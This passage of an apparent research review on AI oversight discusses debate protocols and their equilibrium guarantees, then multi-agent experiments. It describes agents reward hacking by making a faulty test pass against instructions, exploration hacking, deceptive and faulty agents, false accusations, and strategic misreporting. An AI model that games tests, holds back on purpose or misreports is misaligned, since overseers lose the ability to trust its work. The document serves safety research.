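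Combining the two theorems, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in every approximate equilibrium of this kind, Alice answers more than a 1 − 4ε fraction of questions correctly, which is more than 96% when ε is 1%. The equilibrium condition is strict, because it requires that neither player could gain as much as ε/2n by changing strategy. For a 1,000-bit question and the same ε, that threshold is 0.000005, while the last round alone can be worth almost 1.

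### When one side deviates

| Who does what | What the theorems guarantee | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest and Bob does anything | Her average payoff is at least (1 − ε)/n, if her argument is stable and she knows the answers | Whether a lie would have earned her more |
| Alice does anything and Bob responds well to her | Her average payoff is at most her share of right answers divided by n, plus η | Whether her answers are right |
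| Alice lies and Bob plays badly, or still plays as if against an earlier Alice | Nothing | Her payoff and her answers |
| Both are very close to equilibrium | Alice is right on more than 1 − 4ε of questions, if stable arguments exist and she knows the answers | Which questions she gets wrong |

A deviant Bob can take away Alice's reason to be honest, even though he can't take away the minimum payoff she gets if she is honest. In the protocol as Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote it, Alice's answer to the main question affects only the tiny reward in step 1. If Bob thinks "yes" has probability p, she expects p/n for saying "yes" and (1 − p)/n for saying "no". Her later moves don't have to agree with her answer, so she does best by giving whichever answer Bob thinks is more likely. If he puts 90% on the wrong one, lying earns her 0.8/n more than honesty, and she can still collect the later rewards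 for showing that his estimate was wrong.

A competent Bob prevents this by getting his first estimate right often enough. If he rates every claim at 50%, Alice's two answers earn her the same reward, so she has no incentive to prefer the true one.

When Alice is the deviant, Bob can limit her payoff but can't change her answer, which is the one the company uses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging whether training has succeeded by Alice's average payoff. That would expose an Alice who lies often. But when ε is 1%, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 0.99/n, and the theorem allows an Alice who lies on 1% of questions to earn the same amount.

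Bob must also know what Alice knows. A commenter on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two should be similar models and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or her context. A much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't counter.

### How much of the problem is solved

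Beth Barnes, who had led the work on obfuscated arguments with Christiano, praised the mathematics in a comment on the same post. But Barnes didn't think the paper should be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts, and called its title a bit misleading.

Barnes had always seen completeness as the difficulty. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but then also ignores many honest ones. Barnes noted that requiring stability has the same drawback, because it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. Suppose an honest proof has 100 steps and Bob rates each at 99%. Together, his estimates imply that the conclusion has only a 37% chance of being true, but Alice can dispute only one step at a time and gains 0.01 from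 it.

Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. Brown-Cohen and Irving call the protocol a first step and say it doesn't resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Their safety claim is that where no stable argument exists, the protocol may fail to reward the truth but still discourages lies. The table above adds the condition that Bob has to respond well to the Alice he actually faces.

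The protocol of Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, removes that condition. Bob's random choice of subclaim depends only on the structure of Alice's argument, so the same method works against any Alice. It also works on each question, not just on average.

However, the new protocol covers the same stable problems as the old one. Bob can defeat an obfuscated argument of 1,024 assertions by objecting that it is too sensitive, but an honest expert with a 1,024-step proof would lose the same way. Barnes's objection therefore applies here too.

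### An attempt to train it

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to any investigation into scalable oversight. There is one direct attempt to find out what models learn in prover-estimator debate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages that are often several thousand words long.

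Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was right. Both players started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and stronger commercial models stood in for the human judge. The estimator trained in every iteration and the prover in every fifth. This schedule follows Brown-Cohen and colleagues' advice to update the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

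Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from that of the original model. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also failed to improve steadily, and their provers' rewards stayed near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator rated all of them near 50%, although it had access to the passage.

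Guan and Hou write that the players converged to "degenerate strategies", which either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Their figures fit the second description better, because a prover that hardly changed is unlikely to have learned to exploit the estimator, and an estimator that answers 50% to everything conveys no information. In the original protocol, such an estimator would also leave the prover with no incentive to answer correctly.

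These results don't contradict the theorems, which describe play near equilibrium. The models never got near equilibrium, and they didn't meet the other conditions either, because the prover could not produce relevant subclaims, let alone stable ones. Guan and Hou also changed the rewards, training the estimator to minimise its Brier score against the judge's labels, so the game was no longer zero-sum. They didn't test obfuscated arguments.

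Guan and Hou accept that their results don't refute the framework, but they call the failures structural and not merely a matter of scale. Their experiment can't establish that, because the largest model had 8 billion parameters and trained for only 120 iterations. They list model size and computing power among their limitations. They also describe an ordinary debate baseline but give no results for it, so it is unclear whether prover-estimator debate was the problem or whether these models would have struggled with any debate.

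The experiment is better evidence that models may not find an equilibrium even when one exists. The proof is a separate reason for the same caution, because it constructs its estimator from answers that a real training run wouldn't have.

### From the end of training to an equilibrium

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent honest. They use prover-estimator debate as their example. The developer must defend four claims:

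- Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
- In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
- Further training during use keeps the error rate low.
- The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with that many errors.

The theorems concern the second claim, while the first is about the models that training produced. In a *global* equilibrium, neither debater could noticeably raise its average payoff by switching to any other policy. In a *local* equilibrium, neither gains from small changes to its current policy. A developer can get evidence of a local equilibrium by watching rewards level off, but to show that it is also global, the developer has to rule out better policies that training never reached.

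Exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids rewarding strategies, would break this step. If the model never tries a strategy, the training record doesn't show what reward that strategy would have earned, and rewards level off just as they would at a true equilibrium.

Against Bob, the passive challenger from the ordinary debate example, Alice does best by lying, so training teaches her to lie. The passive Bob wins 10% of debates against her, but a competent Bob would win 90%, so the pair is far from a global equilibrium. If Bob never makes a serious objection, more training of the same kind won't change their behavior. The second claim may still be true of every equilibrium, but it doesn't apply to these two models.

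In the sketch, one model plays both sides during training, so a disposition to hold back certain arguments would affect Alice and Bob together.

Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for *exploration guarantees*, meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards. One idea is to have a trusted model attempt the task many times and estimate from the best of those attempts how much reward is available. Another is to hold Alice fixed, train Bob further against her, and see whether her reward falls. If it doesn't, that is evidence that she wasn't holding back. But her reward would also stay high if Bob were holding back, so the developer would need a Bob with a different history.

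Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to get robust guarantees of this kind, and that their overall argument isn't strong with current techniques. The research agenda of UK AISI's alignment team also lists as an open problem how to find some reason to believe that training has reached an equilibrium when it converges.

Even a true equilibrium leaves some errors, and a capable model might choose where they fall. An agent that is wrong on 1% of 10,000 questions gives 100 wrong answers, and a guarantee about its average error rate would still hold if all 100 concerned the same safety test. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error does as much harm as it could. They then restrict the agent to work in which serious sabotage would take more bad actions than its error rate allows.

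## Experiments with one misbehaving model in a group

The guarantees so far concern what an agent has reason to do when a colleague misbehaves, which may differ from what language models actually do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied the models' actual behavior in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents running on six models.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Agents were told not to write code to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. This is a form of *reward hacking*, earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

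### Copying a colleague's cheat

When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record, which showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and labelled it "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

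Live agents had written those records, so the problems on which an agent cheated may have been the ones where cheating was easiest. In later experiments, Vaid planted the records and changed one feature at a time. The table shows the share of agents that cheated in one of these experiments.

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
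| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Luna's 44% is surprising because no colleague had cheated in that condition. The likely cause is a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate test, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and the sentence was left out. So a careless description of the rules can lead agents to cheat before any deviant has acted.

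Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat. Vaid doesn't treat this as a settled ranking of developers, because a study by Hu and co-authors found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Rejecting the cheat helped, but the cheat still influenced later agents. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

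One reason may be that the record shows agents how to cheat, in addition to showing that cheating is tolerated. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, and the cheat was a working example of code that passed. Among agents working alone, an anonymous snippet of such code raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Honest teammates can also add to the pressure to cheat. When the record showed six teammates whose correct code had failed, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

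Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time.

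However, the cheating stopped when the networks moved to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating carried over more strongly within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. These results all come from one kind of programming task, and about four fifths of the agents ran on Luna.

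### Why imitation is not correction

Vaid's agents erred in the same direction as the cheater, so they were not making corrective misreports, which go in the opposite direction to the lie they offset. They also had nothing to offset, because each worked on its own copy of the problem and the software evaluated each agent's code separately.

Direction alone doesn't prove imitation. If agents are rewarded for agreeing, or if a penalty for disagreement ties two agents' rewards together, an honest agent may follow a deviant because doing so earns more reward. Researchers have to vary the rewards to distinguish this from imitation, and Vaid's agents had no stated rewards beyond the "accepted" label. The experiments therefore measure whether honest agents stay honest, but not whether a given incentive keeps them honest.

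The remedies differ too. Since imitation requires an example to copy, Vaid suggests labelling code "accepted" only after it passes hidden tests, and ensuring that warnings arrive before then. When agents could see an unlabelled cheat, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut the number who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In another experiment with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid did not test the alternative of deleting rejected cheats from the record.

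A warning could make corrective misreporting worse, and hiding the colleague's reports wouldn't prevent it, because suspicion of the colleague is enough to cause it. The remedy for this kind of misreporting is to change the rewards, for example by basing them on spot checks.

There is some evidence that warning agents about deviants can do harm even when there are none. In the number-agreement game of Berdoz and colleagues, groups of honest agents running on Qwen3-14B reached valid agreement in 75.4% of runs when the prompt did not mention malicious agents, but in only 59.1% when it said that such agents might exist. The agents had no payoff to protect, so they may just have become slower to trust one another's proposals.

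### When a faulty member spoils the result

Other experiments test whether the group still gets the right answer. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues planted one faulty agent in each of six existing systems. The systems had two to five agents and ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, which are now old models. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts, all scored from 0 to 100.

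The damage varied with how the agents were connected. Linear systems, in which each agent passes its work to the next, lost 23.7 points on average. Flat systems, in which all the agents talk to one another, lost 10.5. Hierarchical systems, which put one agent above others that also talk among themselves, lost 5.5.

There were only two systems of each type, and they differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that every team needs a manager. In the hierarchical systems, several agents attempted the same piece of work, and the agent above them could compare the results. In the linear systems, the faulty agent was the only one writing the code. Redundancy may therefore have helped more than hierarchy did.

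One of the linear systems was a programming team with an analyst, a coder and a tester. It solved 76.2% of problems when all three worked properly. A faulty coder reduced this to 43.3% or 40.9%, depending on how the researchers introduced the errors. They then told every agent to challenge the other agents' work and added an inspector to check and correct messages, which raised the rates to 75.0% and 73.8%, respectively. The inspector always worked properly, so the result doesn't show what would happen if it were the deviant.

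Planted errors sometimes improved the outcome. In one programming task, an agent noticed the planted error and asked another agent to correct it, and that agent also fixed an older bug. This side effect of checking depends on the error being noticeable. The systems coped better with syntax errors than with code that ran but did the wrong thing.

A persistently wrong member can do more damage in an open discussion. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds, with every agent reading the recent messages. One or three of the ten kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked each of the other agents for its own answer. They repeated this with six models and three sets of questions.

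| Members asserting the false answer | Other members who ended with it |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 44.8% |
| 3 of 10 | 60.5% |

With one deviant, about half the group ended on the false answer, counting the deviant, and with three, about seven of the ten did. Three faults in a group of ten is within Eliaz's bound for a majority vote, but the bound doesn't help here because it assumes that non-faulty agents keep what they know, and the discussion changed their answers. A company could avoid much of the damage by collecting answers before the agents talk, when only 0.2% gave the false one, though it would lose whatever the discussion might have added.

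A larger group gave honest agents little extra protection. On the same questions, 39.3% of the honest members of a ten-agent group ended with the false answer, compared with 45.6% of agents left alone with the deviant, and the difference was not statistically significant. Honest agents that switched to the false answer helped to sway others. With three deviants present, an honest agent's chance of switching in a given round was 9% if no other honest agent had switched yet and 66% if five or more had.

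Honest agents often accepted the false answer privately without endorsing it in the discussion. With three deviants, they gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Those that still gave the true answer privately spoke up against the false one in 61.9% of their turns. Knowing more at the start did not reliably help agents resist. On one set of questions, two models each knew 85% of the answers beforehand, but under pressure from three deviants, one abandoned 25% of those answers and the other 80%.

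An agent that has come to believe a falsehood is honest when it reports it, so these reports aren't corrective misreports. They do show a limit common to incentive guarantees. Even if honesty is a dominant strategy, an honest agent reports only what it believes, and here another agent had changed those beliefs. However, the agents couldn't look anything up. A monitor that could read the code might be harder to persuade, especially if its reward depended on being right.

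A group may also fail to settle on any answer. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) describes experiments in which 15 honest agents running on a small Llama model had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50, and all could see one another's proposals. In one set of experiments, with ten runs per condition, they agreed in seven runs with no faulty agents, one run with two faulty agents added, and three runs with four added. In theory, a suitable protocol could have tolerated seven faulty agents.

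A simple software filter fixed most of this. Before each round, it removed the highest and lowest proposals, as many from each end as there were faulty agents, and the groups then agreed in every run. They still agreed when the filter was set for six faulty agents and there were only four, two or none. But the faulty agents were instructed to push towards the extremes, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer adversary could stay within the range of honest proposals. The experiment also measured only agreement. If the numbers had been estimates of risk, the filter would have discarded discoveries made by only a few agents, as a majority vote does.

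### What a deviant costs the others

Few experiments record the honest agents' payoffs. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) reports them for a game with four agents, all running on Gemma 3 12B. In each of 30 rounds, an agent either harvested apples for itself or cleaned to keep the shared supply from running down. Three agents had neutral instructions to maximise their own payoff. The fourth was either benevolent or instructed to deceive the others.

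| Fourth agent | Could they send messages? | Fourth agent's payoff per round | Each neutral agent's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | Yes | 2.17 | 2.07 |
| Deceptive | Yes | 7.87 | 1.21 |
| Benevolent | No | 2.03 | 2.45 |
| Deceptive | No | 3.92 | 2.03 |

This group was not immune in Halpern's sense, because one deceptive member cut the others' payoffs by about 40% when the agents could talk and by about 17% when they couldn't. The group's total payoff was higher with the deceptive member because the well-meaning groups spent too much time cleaning and left apples on the trees, but the three neutral agents got less of that total.

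The same researchers also tested a two-player game in which an agent could stop cooperating with a partner that exploited it. Two neutral agents averaged 2.33 each per round. When a deceptive agent played a neutral one, the deceptive agent averaged 1.69 and the neutral agent 1.55. Deception no longer benefited the deviant, but, as in the bargaining-table example, removing that gain did not protect the other agent.

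*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) comes closer to oversight because any agent could report another for breaking the rules. The agents competed for reward in three simulated settings: marketing on social media, running chatbot services and fishing from a shared lake. In the simplest version, a single report removed the accused agent, which earned nothing afterwards.

Half the agents in these groups were deviant, so the results don't isolate the effect of a single deviant. Some had become generally misaligned after training on bad advice or insecure code unrelated to the simulations. In the marketing and chatbot settings, these agents filed false reports against competitors, and the rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Their reports were mostly accurate in the fishing setting, where an agent gained by removing whoever was overfishing.

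Ye and Steinhardt got better results by keeping a reliability score for each agent and penalising repeated false reports more and more heavily. At the same rate of removing bad agents, their best version wrongly removed half as many good ones as the simple rule did. The experiment is evidence that payoffs can be protected, at least partly, but it is weaker evidence about incentives, because under the simple rule a falsely accused good agent was removed before it could retaliate with a false accusation of its own.

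### A test for corrective misreports

None of these experiments shows whether an honest model will misreport to offset another model's lie. To find out, researchers would have to give models rewards that depend on one another's reports, plant a deviant and measure whether the others' reports change. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* describes models whose reports responded to stated rewards, but its experiments included no planted deviant. Qiu and colleagues planted deceptive models in their peer-scoring experiments, but they measured accuracy and scores, not whether the honest models changed their reports.

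Bergemann and Morris's testing example would suit such an experiment because it gives an exact prediction. Suppose one model plays with four scripted colleagues. The researchers tell the model that the risk in its own part is 0.5, how its payoff depends on the reports, and that one named colleague will overstate by 0.3 while the other three are honest. The model's best report is then 0.5 − 0.3γ, where γ is the weight it puts on its colleagues' findings.

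| γ | What the named colleague does | Report if the model corrects | Report if the model imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Overstates by 0.3 | 0.50 | Above 0.50 |
| 0.2 | Overstates by 0.3 | 0.44 | Above 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Overstates by 0.3 | 0.35 | Above 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Understates by 0.3 | 0.65 | Below 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Reports honestly | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An honest model would report 0.50 in every row. A correcting model would move its report away from the deviant's, and further as γ rises, whereas the size of an imitating model's shift should not depend on γ. Stating the finding outright makes it easier to tell a false report from an honest mistake. The researchers should also ask the model what it found, in private and with no reward attached. If that answer has also moved, the deviant has confused or persuaded the model, and the false report isn't strategic.

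The row in which γ is 0 tests the agents' understanding, since no agent can gain from a false report there. This matters because agents that fail to see that honesty is best may lie in response to what they expect others to report, as *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) points out. Models also don't always become more honest when the rules make lying pointless. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* found that agents told the truth more often than people do in comparable experiments. But one procedure under which lying can never benefit an agent did not always produce more honesty than EADA, under which it sometimes can.

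The expected shifts are small compared with the noise in models' reports. In *Strategic Calibration*, a model's stated confidence changed by 0.185 on average even when the researchers asked again neutrally. If reports in the new experiment were equally noisy and roughly normally distributed, detecting a shift of 0.06 with 80% power would take about 235 independent reports per condition, and detecting a shift of 0.15 would take about 40. Starting with a γ of 0.5 would be sensible.

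If the models stayed honest, they might be unwilling to misreport or just unable to work out the best report. A calculator that shows the payoff from each possible report would help distinguish these explanations. *Strategic Calibration* describes such a calculator, which left the choice of report to the model. Under an ordinary accuracy score, 75.3% of eligible agents with the calculator exaggerated enough to win selection. Only 2.1% did when the rules also cancelled the benefit of being selected, so models can evidently act on payoffs once they see them.

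The next step would be to replace the three honest scripts with live models, which would test the decision and the payoffs as well as the reports. Their corrections should halve the error in the total at a γ of 0.2, according to the earlier calculation. Another version would have no deviant, only a warning that one unnamed colleague may be overstating. If the reports still fell, the warning alone would have caused the error.

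These experiments would still test models on payoffs described in a prompt. Payoffs that are training rewards matter more to a developer. Researchers could train models in groups that contain the scripted deviant, then move them to groups where everyone is honest and see whether they keep understating. Vaid found that imitation mostly faded when a fresh agent took over, but those models' weights never changed. Misreporting that training has rewarded may be more persistent.
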